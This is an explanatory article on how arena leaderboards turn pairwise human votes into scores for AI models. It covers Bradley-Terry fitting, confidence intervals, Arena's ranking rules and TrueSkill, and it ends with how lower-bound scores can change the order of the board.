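# Lower-bound scores for ranking AI models from pairwise human votes

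## How pairwise votes become a leaderboard

An arena leaderboard ranks AI models using votes from people who compare the models' answers. A visitor to the site types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. From these votes, the site estimates a single score for each model and ranks the models by score. The best-known site, Arena, began in 2023 as a university research project called Chatbot Arena. It later became a company and was called LMArena for a while. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes.

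AI developers cite these rankings widely, and the gaps near the top are small, so it matters how a site handles the uncertainty in its scores. Some rating systems for games handle it cautiously. TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players online, can rank each player by a figure that the player's true skill very probably exceeds. A lower-bound score would apply the same idea to AI models. The site would subtract a fixed multiple of the uncertainty from each model's estimated score and rank the models by the result.

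### From a prompt to a row of data

According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a user enters a prompt, sees two answers and votes. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers and draws new models for the next prompt. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site also excludes votes from a mode in which users choose two models by name.

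*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the project's founding paper, describes two buttons for users who cannot choose, "tie" and "both are bad". Since March 2026, the site has also turned one in ten of its ordinary one-model chats into a battle. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that votes from these battles have counted since May, but only when the user picks a side, so they include no ties.

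Arena filters out some votes before computing the ranking. It caps the number of votes on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4 percent) and drops users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary.

Each surviving vote becomes one row in a table with a column for every model. The row has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. It also records the outcome as 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, a convention that appears in the December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site then.

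The treatment of ties matters because roughly a quarter of votes are ties. In mid-November 2026 the top entry on the Arena text board had 4,273 votes, but 3,309 on the version that Arena computes without ties. Ties pull every pair of models towards even odds, so excluding them widens the gap between the first and fourth entries from 19 points to 24.

### Strength and the 400-point scale

The table of votes does not contain a ranking. To get one, a statistician has to assume something about how votes come about, and the usual assumption is that each model has a single unknown number, its strength, which governs how often it wins. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put it into its standard form in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, if two models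 have positive strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

a / (a + b).

A model with strength 3 thus beats a model with strength 1 in three votes out of four. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into a difference, which is easier to work with, so from here on "strength" means the logarithm. The log-odds that one model beats another equal the difference between their strengths. Adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change these odds, so a site has to set the zero point by convention.

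The 427 models on Arena's board form 90,951 possible pairs, each of which could in principle have its own win rate. The Bradley-Terry model replaces those win rates with 426 free numbers. Fang and colleagues point out that this simplification prevents the Bradley-Terry model from representing a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

Published scores are strengths on a stretched scale, which chess players will recognise. The notebook code from Chatbot Arena that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) walks through sets the scale at 400, the base at 10 and the starting value at 1000. A lead of 400 points then means odds of 10 to 1, and in general

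chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score)/400)).

Arena calls the rescaling purely cosmetic, since it leaves every predicted win rate as it was. It does affect how people read the board. Four-digit scores make small differences look solid, and the formula turns them back into something one can picture:

| Lead in points | Share of votes the leader wins (a tie counts as half) |
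|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena board by 7 points over Gemini 4 Argon. If the rating model is right, voters comparing the two would prefer Carbon about 51 percent of the time. Even the 87-point gap between first and hundredth place on the mid-November board means the leader would win about 62 percent of votes between the two.

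### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

Chatbot Arena first computed its scores with the Elo system, which the chess world has used for more than 60 years. Elo works online, meaning that it updates two ratings after every game and then has no further use for the game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result comes from the win-chance formula above. The constant K sets how far one game can move a rating. A large K lets a newcomer climb quickly but makes everyone's rating fluctuate more.

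Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, even when the wins and losses are the same. Suppose two models both start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If the first model wins and then loses, it ends at 998.5, because it was the favourite in the second game and so lost more points than it had gained in the first. If it loses and then wins, it ends at 1001.5.

Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players improve and decline. It also lets federations update ratings without holding every game in one place. LMSYS argued that neither advantage matters for AI models, because most models do not change after release and the site has the complete history of votes. LMSYS had also found Elo ratings unsteady in practice. Running Elo on 1,000 random orderings of the votes steadied the scores, but the confidence intervals from those runs were too wide.

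In December 2023, with about 130,000 votes, Arena switched from online Elo to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once. The fit uses maximum likelihood to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient for each AI model. At the solution, each AI model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, and the order of the votes has no effect. The fitted scores settle as votes accumulate. Online Elo scores never settle, which Arena describes as both a benefit and a drawback, because they can also follow a model that changes over time.

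The switch made the assumption of fixed strength more important. Companies can change a model they serve over the internet without notice, so LMSYS began to list dated versions separately. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether voters really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed over the summer.

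### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is about 70, so the fit puts A about 70 points ahead. Another hundred votes between the same models might easily split 55 to 45, or 66 to 34. The standard error measures this variation. It is the typical distance between an estimate from a limited number of votes and the value the estimate would approach as more votes of the same kind were added. Here it is about 35 points.

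A 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the voting were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the value being estimated. In the example, the interval for A's lead is 70 ± 69 points, so a hundred votes are barely enough to show that A is ahead. With a thousand votes split in the same proportion, the interval would be 70 ± 22 points.

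The code that computes the leaderboard is public, and the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank* shows the same arithmetic on real data. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors, or 6.46 points, gives the printed limits of 1117.61 and 1130.53. An earlier preview of the same model had fewer votes and a variance of 65.67, so its interval is wider, at about 16 points either way.

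For a model that wins about half its votes, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the half-width of the interval is close to 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so halving the interval takes about four times the votes. This rule of thumb ignores the uncertainty in the opponents' scores, but it comes close for most of the Arena board of mid-November 2026. It gives 10.4 points for the entry with 4,273 votes and 4.7 for the entry with 20,779 votes, while the board lists 10 and 5. The rule gives too narrow an interval at the highest vote counts. An old Anthropic model with 194,909 votes has a published interval of ±3, twice what the rule predicts.

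### When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong

One number doesn't capture everything about how a language model fares with human voters. Statisticians call a mismatch between a fitted statistical model and the process that produced the data misspecification. It is a problem for the standard error in particular, because the textbook formula assumes the fitted model is exactly true.

The uncertainty of the fitted scores depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values, and on how much random scatter the individual votes add. A sharper optimum means less uncertainty. If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the scatter can be derived from the sharpness, so the textbook formula computes only the sharpness. The "sandwich" formula instead measures the scatter directly, from the differences between the actual votes and the predicted probabilities. It gets its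 name from placing that measurement between two copies of the sharpness term. Chiang and colleagues adopted it because Peter Huber and Halbert White had proved that, in large samples, such intervals remain valid even when the model is misspecified.

The sandwich intervals, however, are valid only for the scores that would fit best if the votes were unlimited. When preferences run in cycles, the models have no true strengths for those scores to match. For example, three models might beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, each winning 70 percent of the votes against the model it beats. If all three pairs meet equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal, and with enough votes the intervals narrow around equal scores even though every match-up is lopsided. Standard errors also measure only sampling error, so no formula for them will reveal voters' biases or show that developers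 tested several versions in private and published the best.

The same example shows why the mix of pairings matters. If 80 percent of the votes are between rock and scissors, the best-fitting score for rock is about 59 points above the score for paper, even though paper beats rock 70 percent of the time. The mix would affect only the precision of the scores if the Bradley-Terry model were correct, but it changes what the scores estimate when the model is misspecified.

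Chiang and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair would meet. If A and B meet ten times as often as A and C, each vote between A and C counts ten times as much, so the fit approximates a tournament in which every pair meets equally often. They also checked their intervals by simulation and found that coverage stayed close to the stated level regardless of the number of models. But they simulated the votes from a Bradley-Terry model, so the test could not show how the intervals perform when that model fails, and the support for them in that case is mathematical.

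### Arena's procedure since 2025

The 2024 paper announced sandwich intervals, but the live site kept computing its intervals with the bootstrap until 23 July 2025. The bootstrap randomly draws a new set of votes from the original set, refits all the scores, repeats this many times and takes the spread of the results. Arena replaced it with a closed-form equation, which gives the intervals in a single calculation. The equation comes from the central limit theorem for estimators of this type and has the sandwich structure. Arena reported that the two methods agreed closely and that the new one needed a fraction of the computing time.

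The same update introduced an improved scheme for weighting battles by the inverse of their frequency. Vote counts are uneven because new models have few votes and retired models can gain no more. The weights stop the most frequent pairings from dominating the fit, but they also widen the intervals, because a few heavily weighted votes can move a score a long way. LMArena later released the whole procedure as the Arena-Rank package.

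Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that with reweighting the scores "remain unbiased" however the site chooses its pairings. At best, this is true of one source of bias, and only if every pair of models has some chance of being matched. Arena never matched a model it retired in 2024 with a model from 2026, so there are no votes between them to reweight. The fit compares such models through chains of common opponents, which works to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

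Under the policy, Arena also waits to list a model until its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. By the rule of thumb above, 1,000 votes give an interval of about 21 points either way. One model on the mid-November board had only 819 votes, perhaps because later filtering had removed some. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has tagged a score "preliminary" if it was collected while the model was anonymous and unreleased. The tag stays until the model has received enough new votes after its release.

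When Arena knows of a bias in the votes, it can add a column for it to the regression. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang did this for answer length and formatting in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Their length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so the difference between 20 and 40 words is large, while that between 500 and 520 is negligible. The regression estimates a coefficient for length alongside the models' strengths, so it attributes the part of a model's success associated with long answers to length instead of including it in the model's score. In May 2026 Arena added two more columns for the battles it inserts into ordinary chats. One accounts for an advantage for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

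How well such corrections work depends on which columns the regression includes. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer with step-by-step reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. The regression cannot show how much of the resulting preference is due to length.

### From scores to ranks

Until November 2025 Arena did not simply sort its models by score. Chiang and colleagues had defined a model's rank as

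1 + the number of models whose lower limit lies above this model's upper limit.

A model thus lost a place only to rivals whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Models with overlapping intervals often shared a rank, and on 16 October 2025 several tied for first on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025). A leaderboard screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog has a column headed "Rank (UB)", presumably for "upper bound".

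The rule came with a proof that, with high probability, it would rank no model lower than it deserved. However, a model with few votes has a wide interval and so a high upper limit, and few rivals have lower limits above it. Uncertainty therefore improved a model's rank, whereas a cautious rule would lower it. Exchanging the upper and lower limits would give the reverse guarantee, that no model ranks higher than it deserves. The paper that proposed the rule mentioned this version but did not adopt it.

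Arena now gives each model a unique rank by its score alone, with a rank spread beside it. Arena defines the two ends of the spread as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

The best rank is the old published rank under a new name. It supposes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval while every other model's is at the bottom. The worst rank supposes the reverse, and it is the cautious version that the 2024 paper had mentioned in passing. Since the old rule survives as one end of the spread, the current board reveals what it would have done. These four entries come from the Arena board of mid-November 2026:

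| Developer of the model | Score | Votes | Best rank (old rule) | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13 | 34 |
| Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9 | 50 |
| Meta | 1322 ± 5 | 29,775 | 250 | 280 |
| Ai2 | 1321 ± 21 | 819 | 225 | 295 |

The first two models, from Moonshot and OpenAI, have the same rounded score. Eight models have lower limits above Moonshot's upper limit of 1495, and twelve have lower limits above OpenAI's upper limit of 1489, so the old rule would have put the Moonshot model four places higher with one eleventh as many votes. In the second pair, the Ai2 model has a lower score than Meta's but would still have ranked 25 places above it.

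The rank spread is not an exact 95 percent interval for a model's rank. Each score's interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true score, so about 21 of the 427 intervals will miss on average, and a model's rank depends on all of them. Chiang and colleagues said that ranks technically call for wider intervals that hold for all models together, but Arena-Rank outputs ordinary intervals, calculated for each model separately. However, requiring two intervals not to overlap is a strict test. For two independent and equally uncertain scores, the gap must be 3.9 standard errors, compared with 2.8 in the usual test for a difference. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the net effect will vary across the leaderboard.

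None of this affects the order in which the models are listed. In mid-November, Google's top entry was listed first with a score of 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and another Google model was second with 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. Both had a rank spread of 1 to 3.

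## How TrueSkill represents skill as a belief

A Bradley-Terry fit gives each model a score, and a second calculation gives that score a standard error. TrueSkill instead stores a mean and a spread for each player from the start, and updates both with each new result. These two numbers describe a bell curve over the strengths the player might have. Statisticians call such a curve a belief, meaning a probability distribution over something unknown.

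*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) describes the rating system that Microsoft was running on Xbox 360 Live, its online console gaming service. Microsoft needed ratings for team games and eight-player free-for-alls, which have no counterpart in arena voting. The two-player version covers an ordinary vote, with the two AI models as the players.

TrueSkill's Gaussian belief about each player came from Glicko, a rating system the statistician Mark Glickman invented for chess in the mid-1990s. In *Glicko-Boost*, Glickman calls Glicko's second number for each player, the "ratings deviation", the main innovation. A player with a large deviation gains or loses more points per game, and results against that player change opponents' ratings less. Glicko uses the same logistic win curve and 400-point scale as Arena, and counts a draw as half a win. TrueSkill replaced the logistic curve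 with a Gaussian one, so team and many-player games take less computation. Microsoft Research says the two systems behave very similarly for two-player games.

### Skill, performance and draws

In TrueSkill, "skill" means the same as strength, and each player's skill is one unknown number. TrueSkill starts with a prior, which is the belief about that number before the player has any results. On Xbox Live, the prior was a Gaussian with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3 (about 8.33), so nearly all of the probability lay between 0 and 50.

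Players do not perform at exactly their skill in every game. In each game, TrueSkill assumes, a player's performance is a random draw from a second Gaussian, centred on the player's skill, with a standard deviation called β (beta). The player with the higher performance wins. This is a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist who proposed it for comparative judgements in the 1920s. For an arena, the performance is the quality of one answer to one prompt. If both skills were known, the win chance would be

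chance that A beats B = Φ((A's skill − B's skill) / (√2 × β)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because both performances vary.

TrueSkill handles draws with one more number, the draw margin ε. A game is a draw if the two performances differ by no more than ε. Herbrich and colleagues set the margin from the share of draws in each type of game. About a quarter of Arena's votes are ties, which corresponds to a margin of 0.45 β for two equal models. The Bradley-Terry fit has no such margin, so Arena has to enter a tie as half a win and half a loss.

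### Sigma and beta

TrueSkill has two standard deviations that are easy to confuse. The belief spread, σ (sigma), is the uncertainty about a model's strength, and it shrinks as votes arrive. The performance spread, β (beta), is how much the quality of the model's answers varies. More votes don't reduce β, because a model whose strength is known exactly still writes some good answers and some bad ones.

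By the formula above, a player who leads by one β wins 76 percent of games. (*The Math Behind TrueSkill* (Moser, 2010) rounds this up to 80.) That win rate corresponds to a 200-point lead on Arena's scale, so one β is worth about 200 points. The top entry in mid-November 2026 had a score of 1526 ± 10, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. The uncertainty in that model's score was therefore about one-fortieth of the variation among its answers.

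Votes alone cannot determine the size of β, because doubling both β and every skill leaves all the win chances unchanged. β therefore sets the unit of the scale. The data can inform the ratio of β to the prior's standard deviation. On Xbox Live this ratio was 0.5. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) found in *TrueSkill Through Time* that a ratio of 1.2 best fitted 150 years of chess results.

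### One vote between two new models

After each result, TrueSkill uses Bayes' rule to revise a belief by multiplying the old curve by the probability of that result at each possible skill, then rescaling. A win makes high skills more plausible and low ones less so. The exact updated curve is slightly lopsided and would become more complicated with every further game, so TrueSkill replaces it with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This step, called moment matching, lets two numbers describe each belief.

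For two players it leads to short equations. Let the winner have mean μ₁ and spread σ₁ before the game, and the loser μ₂ and σ₂. Then

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²

t = (μ₁ − μ₂ − ε) / c

winner's new mean = μ₁ + (σ₁² / c) × v

loser's new mean = μ₂ − (σ₂² / c) × v

winner's new variance = σ₁² × (1 − (σ₁² / c²) × w)

loser's new variance = σ₂² × (1 − (σ₂² / c²) × w).

The quantity c combines the uncertainty in both players' performances and skills. The factor v is φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and w is v × (v + t). Both factors are larger when the result is more surprising. With no draws, if a player whose mean is 2c higher wins, v is 0.055 and little changes. If the same player loses, v is 2.37 and the means move 43 times as far.

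Two new AI models each start with mean 25 and σ = 25/3. With β = 25/6 and no draws, c² is 173.6 and c is 13.18. The means are equal, so t is 0, which gives v = 0.798 and w = 0.637. The winner's mean rises by 69.44 / 13.18 × 0.798, or 4.2 points, and the loser's mean falls by the same amount. Each variance falls by about a quarter.

| | Mean before | σ before | Mean after | σ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
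| Winner | 25 | 8.33 | 29.2 | 7.19 |
| Loser | 25 | 8.33 | 20.8 | 7.19 |

β is still 25/6 for both. The mean gap of 8.4 points amounts to a prediction that the winner would beat the loser again 76 percent of the time, which is a lot to conclude from one vote. The prediction is so strong because the prior allows for very large differences in skill.

The two changes are the same size only because the two models' skills were equally uncertain. If the loser had been an established model with σ = 1, the newcomer would have gained 5.4 points and the established model would have lost 0.08. Elo with a single K for all players moves both by the same amount.

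A tie between two newcomers would leave both means at 25 but, with the draw margin that fits Arena's tie rate, would cut σ to 6.5, further than a win does. A tie reduces uncertainty more because it limits the skill gap in both directions, while a win shows only that one model is probably better, not by how much.

### Why the order of votes matters

If the loser of the first vote wins the second, the result is an upset, so v rises to 1.30 and the means move by 5.7 points, compared with 4.2 after the first vote. The later winner ends at 26.5 and the other model at 23.5. Although each has won once, TrueSkill gives the later winner a 62 percent chance of winning the next vote. If the two votes had come in the opposite order, the other model would have that advantage. A calculation that ignored the order would put both models at 25, since nothing else distinguishes them.

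Some of the discrepancy comes from forcing the lopsided curve into a Gaussian shape, but most of it comes from dropping the correlation between the beliefs about the two models. After the first vote, that correlation should be 0.34, because if the loser turns out to be strong, the winner is probably strong too. TrueSkill stores a separate mean and spread for each player, so it loses the correlation and treats the gap between the two models as more uncertain than it is. The second vote then moves the gap too far. If the update had kept the correlation, the gap after two votes would be 0.9 points instead of 3.1.

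Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) found this decoupling in nearly every rating method they reviewed in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*. It keeps the computation needed to process a game from growing with the number of players, which matters to a service with millions of players but is unnecessary for ranking 427 AI models.

A standard fix for the order problem is to go over the data repeatedly. Minka (2001), in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, observed that one-pass methods suffer because information they discard early may turn out to matter later. Minka's algorithm takes one result at a time, removes its old contribution from the beliefs, and adds a new one computed in light of everything else. It repeats this until the beliefs stop changing, typically after four or five passes. Without the removal step, each pass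 would count the same votes again.

Dangauthier and colleagues applied this to TrueSkill, and at convergence the order of games within a year no longer affected the skill estimates. Their version also uses later results to correct earlier opponents' estimates. Suppose A beats B, and B later beats a very strong C. One-pass TrueSkill then raises its estimate of B but not of A, while their version raises both. In an arena, the one-pass method would underrate a model that was retired before its opponents' strength became clear.

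They fitted 3.5 million chess games in under ten minutes on a Pentium 4, so Arena's nine million votes would be easy to fit today. *TrueSkillThroughTime* (Landfried and Mocskos, 2025) provides the method as a free package. An arena that has its whole voting record gains little from the one-pass version, for much the same reasons that Chatbot Arena moved away from online Elo.

### Players who change

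Without a further term, σ would shrink towards zero and the ratings would eventually stop responding. Human players improve, get rusty or change their style, so TrueSkill assumes a small random change in skill between one game and the next. Before each update it adds a fixed amount to the variance:

σ² becomes σ² + τ².

Xbox Live set τ to a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation, or 0.083. This dynamics term can lower a player's rank after a win, as Microsoft Research explains in reply to a racing game player who beat three lower-ranked opponents and dropped about 50 places. The win was so predictable that it gave the system no new information, but τ had already increased σ slightly. Because the leaderboard ranked players by their mean minus three σ, the increase lowered the player's rank.

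Chess data support the assumption that skill drifts. Dangauthier and colleagues compared values of τ and found that the best fit lay between skill that stays constant over a lifetime and skill that is unrelated from one year to the next.

The skill of a language model with fixed weights doesn't change, so τ should be zero. In evenly matched games, σ stops falling once the information from each game only just offsets the variance that τ adds. With the Xbox values, this would happen at σ = 0.79, or just under 40 points on Arena's scale. The 95 percent interval would then never be narrower than about 75 points either way, however many votes a model received, on a board where 87 points separate first place from hundredth. Each vote would also lose half its influence after about 60 more votes. Microsoft designed the system to follow a substantial change in skill within 50 to 100 games, which is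 sensible for a person learning a game but wasteful for a model with 20,000 votes.

The harder case is when a developer changes a model without notice but keeps its name. With τ at zero, the model's score settles on a blend of the old and new versions' strengths, and σ keeps shrinking around a strength that neither version has. A Bradley-Terry fit has the same problem.

The dynamics term still describes silent updates poorly. A silent update is a single jump on an unknown date, whereas TrueSkill assumes a long series of tiny random steps, one per game. Because the steps partly cancel, a model with ten times as many votes as another would drift about three times as far in a month, rather than ten times. At the Xbox setting, a change as large as the 49 points between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 would be ordinary after 150 votes. Glicko's uncertainty grows with calendar time instead,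 which makes more sense here, although that growth is also gradual.

Glickman's later system, Glicko-Boost, comes closer. If a player's results in a month beat expectations by more than 1.96 standard deviations, it widens the player's deviation and recomputes that month's ratings, so the player's rating can move further. An arena could use a similar test to detect when a model has changed. The test would also have to detect declines, because Glickman's detects only sudden improvements and the June version of GPT-4 scored lower than the March one. When the date of a change is known, it is simpler to list each dated version as a separate entry, as LMSYS began to do.

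### The Halo 2 comparison

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of games from the beta test of the shooter Halo 2. Both systems predicted the order of the teams before each game, and the error was the share of teams placed in the wrong order. Because well-matched games are hard for any system to predict, the researchers also took the 20% of games that each system rated as most even and measured the other system's error on them.

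| Type of game | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, games TrueSkill picked | TrueSkill, games Elo picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free for All (8 players) | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| Small Teams (4 against 4) | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
| Head to Head (1 against 1) | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
| Large Teams (8 against 8) | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

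On all games, the largest improvement is 1.34 percentage points, and in Small Teams TrueSkill did slightly worse. Herbrich and colleagues did not give standard errors, so it is hard to say how much of these small differences is due to chance. In a separate test of how well each system identified even matches, TrueSkill again did worse in Small Teams. They suggested that its assumption that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances may not hold for capture-the-flag, which made up most Small Teams games.

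TrueSkill does better than Elo on the second test in every type of game, by almost ten points in Head to Head. This is probably because two newcomers with similar Elo ratings look evenly matched even though their skills are still uncertain. TrueSkill counts high uncertainty against a match, so the pairs it picks are more likely to have close games.

Most of TrueSkill's advantage comes early in a player's career. *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) compares Elo and TrueSkill ratings for Halo 2 players. Across the whole population, the Elo ratings still clustered around the starting value, while the TrueSkill ratings had spread out. Among players with at least 50 games, the two distributions began to match.

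Head to Head is the part of the data most like an arena vote, and TrueSkill's gain there on all games was 0.8 points. This is little evidence about whether Arena should change its method, because the test compared TrueSkill with online Elo with a fixed K of 24, which Chatbot Arena gave up in 2023, and not with a Bradley-Terry fit to the complete record. Elo in this test also used a Gaussian curve, so the results don't show whether a Gaussian or a logistic curve is better.

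Later evidence from sport is mixed. Duffield and colleagues tuned several systems on three years of results and scored their probability forecasts for the following year (lower is better). A version of TrueSkill with drift beat Elo at football (0.961 against 0.973) and at chess (0.978 against 1.001). At women's tennis it did clearly worse, scoring 0.668 against Elo's 0.636, where guessing 50 percent every time would score 0.693. The same model fitted without the Gaussian approximation scored 0.639, so the approximation seems to be the cause. They suspect it led the tuning to choose poor parameter values.

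### What a belief adds to a standard error

TrueSkill and Bradley-Terry give nearly the same results when drift is switched off and there are plenty of votes. For a model in even matches against opponents whose skill is already well established, TrueSkill's σ on Arena's scale is just under 350 divided by the square root of the number of votes. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 680 divided by the same square root, which is the rule of thumb for the half-width of a Bradley-Terry interval. Any advantage TrueSkill offers an arena therefore comes mostly in the first few hundred votes.

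The prior matters most when a model has few votes. A model that has won all of its first three votes has no finite Bradley-Terry score, because raising the score always improves the fit. Arena avoids the problem by waiting for at least 1,000 votes. TrueSkill gives a usable score at once, but the Xbox prior is far too wide for this purpose. Its standard deviation is equivalent to about 400 Arena points, which implies that the best of 427 models should score about 1,200 points above the middle of the board. In mid-November 2026 the leader was at most about 200 points above it. Under the Xbox prior, three straight wins over average opponents of known strength would raise a newcomer's mean about 400 points above theirs, past every model on the board, and only a penalty for uncertainty would keep it from first place. A prior matched to the spread of real scores would raise the mean less. A site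 could also add a prior to its Bradley-Terry fit, where it would penalize extreme scores.

Microsoft Research's estimates of how quickly TrueSkill learns do not apply to an arena. For two-player games, it estimates a minimum of 12 games per player, and up to three times as many in practice. The calculation assumes that the better player always wins, so each game answers one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information. When votes between two models split 51 to 49, each vote carries only about 0.0003 bits about which model is better, and no choice of prior or update rule can increase that.

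A belief also lets us calculate the probability that one model is stronger than another. If we treat the scores and standard errors of Google's top two entries as independent Gaussian beliefs, there is about a 76 percent chance that the first is stronger than the second. A confidence interval does not strictly justify such a statement, because it describes how a procedure would perform over many repetitions. With thousands of votes and a mild prior, however, the two approaches give nearly the same numbers.

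TrueSkill also supplies a rule for choosing matches. It scores a possible pairing by how likely a draw would be, compared with a draw between two equal players of known skill:

quality = √(2β² / c²) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2c²)).

Two newcomers with equal means have a match quality of 0.45. A newcomer and an established average player have a match quality of 0.58, and this pairing also reveals more about the newcomer, whose σ falls to about 6.3 after one result, compared with 7.2 after playing another newcomer. A game service uses match quality to find an opponent for someone who is already waiting to play. An arena chooses both sides, so if it always took the highest-quality pairing, it would keep matching established models with each other and never test a new one. It would need a rule that prioritizes models with uncertain ratings, which it could base on Bradley-Terry standard errors just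 as easily. TrueSkill's other main extension of Elo, its handling of teams, isn't useful for votes between two single models.

Despite these gains, TrueSkill has no counterpart to the sandwich formula, which measures the actual scatter of the votes instead of taking it from the model. TrueSkill calculates each reduction in σ from its assumed Gaussians and β, so σ can still shrink as usual when those assumptions are wrong.

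Arena gives extra weight to votes from rare pairings. If a site using TrueSkill imitated a weight of ten by applying the same vote ten times, σ would shrink as though ten people had voted. If all of a model's votes carried that weight, its σ would be about three times too small. The site could avoid this by bootstrapping a weighted batch version of TrueSkill, much as Arena once did with its own fit, but it would have to recompute every belief many times.

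## What a lower-bound score is and when it changes the order

TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player, but a leaderboard can sort by only one. Sorting by the mean ignores how unsure the system is of each player. A lower-bound score combines the two numbers:

lower-bound score = estimate − k × uncertainty.

The estimate and its uncertainty are the mean and the belief spread σ in TrueSkill, and the published score and its standard error in a Bradley-Terry fit. The board's operator chooses the multiplier k, and a larger k makes the ranking more cautious. If k is 0, the board sorts by score alone, as Arena does now. If k is 1.96, the lower bound is the lower end of the 95 percent interval, which Arena already publishes.

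If the belief about a model is Gaussian, each k leaves a fixed chance that the model's true strength lies below even its lower-bound score:

| k | Chance that the true strength is lower still |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.64 | 5% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% |
| 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

### Why new Xbox Live players started at zero

Xbox Live set k to 3. Herbrich and colleagues wanted the top of each leaderboard to hold only players who were highly skilled with high certainty and who had worked their way up from zero. New players start at zero because the prior has a mean of 25 and a σ of 25/3, and 25 − 3 × 25/3 = 0. Microsoft displayed this lower-bound score, but it chose opponents with a match-quality formula that used the mean and σ separately.

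Much of a newcomer's early rise on such a board comes from playing, because σ shrinks with more games. When two newcomers play their first game, the winner's mean rises to 29.2 and σ falls to 7.19, so the displayed score goes from 0 to 7.6. The loser's mean drops by 4.2 points, but the smaller σ offsets most of that, leaving a displayed score of −0.8. If they draw instead, both means stay the same, but both displayed scores rise to about 5.6. An exactly average player would eventually climb from 0 to about 22.6 with no change in the mean. At that point the Xbox settings stop σ from falling further.

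Elo chess ratings handle the same problem with a cut-off. A rating is provisional until the player has finished a fixed number of games, say 20. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes works the same way. A cut-off treats models with 999 and 1,001 votes very differently, but treats models with 1,001 and 80,000 votes the same. The lower-bound penalty instead shrinks gradually as a model gets more votes.

Herbrich and colleagues call the mean minus three σ the "1% lower quantile", which is wrong for a Gaussian. The chance of a true skill below that point is about 0.13 percent, or one in 740 (see the table). The 1 percent quantile lies 2.33 σ below the mean, and using it would start a newcomer at 5.6 instead of zero. The error made little difference to a games service, but on a close leaderboard the choice between 2.33 and 3 can decide which model ranks higher.

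All these percentages also depend on the bell shape. For any distribution with a finite variance, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance of falling three or more σ below the mean is at most 10 percent.

### The condition for a swap

Suppose model A has a higher score than model B. Let μ stand for a score and σ for its standard error. B overtakes A on the lower-bound ranking when

μB − kσB > μA − kσA,

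which rearranges to

μA − μB < k × (σA − σB).

So the leader loses its place only if its lead is smaller than k times the difference in uncertainty. If the two models' ratings are equally uncertain, that difference is zero and no value of k can reverse their order. A leaderboard on which every interval was ±20 would therefore keep its order. If the leader's rating is the more certain of the two, ranking by lower bound widens its lead.

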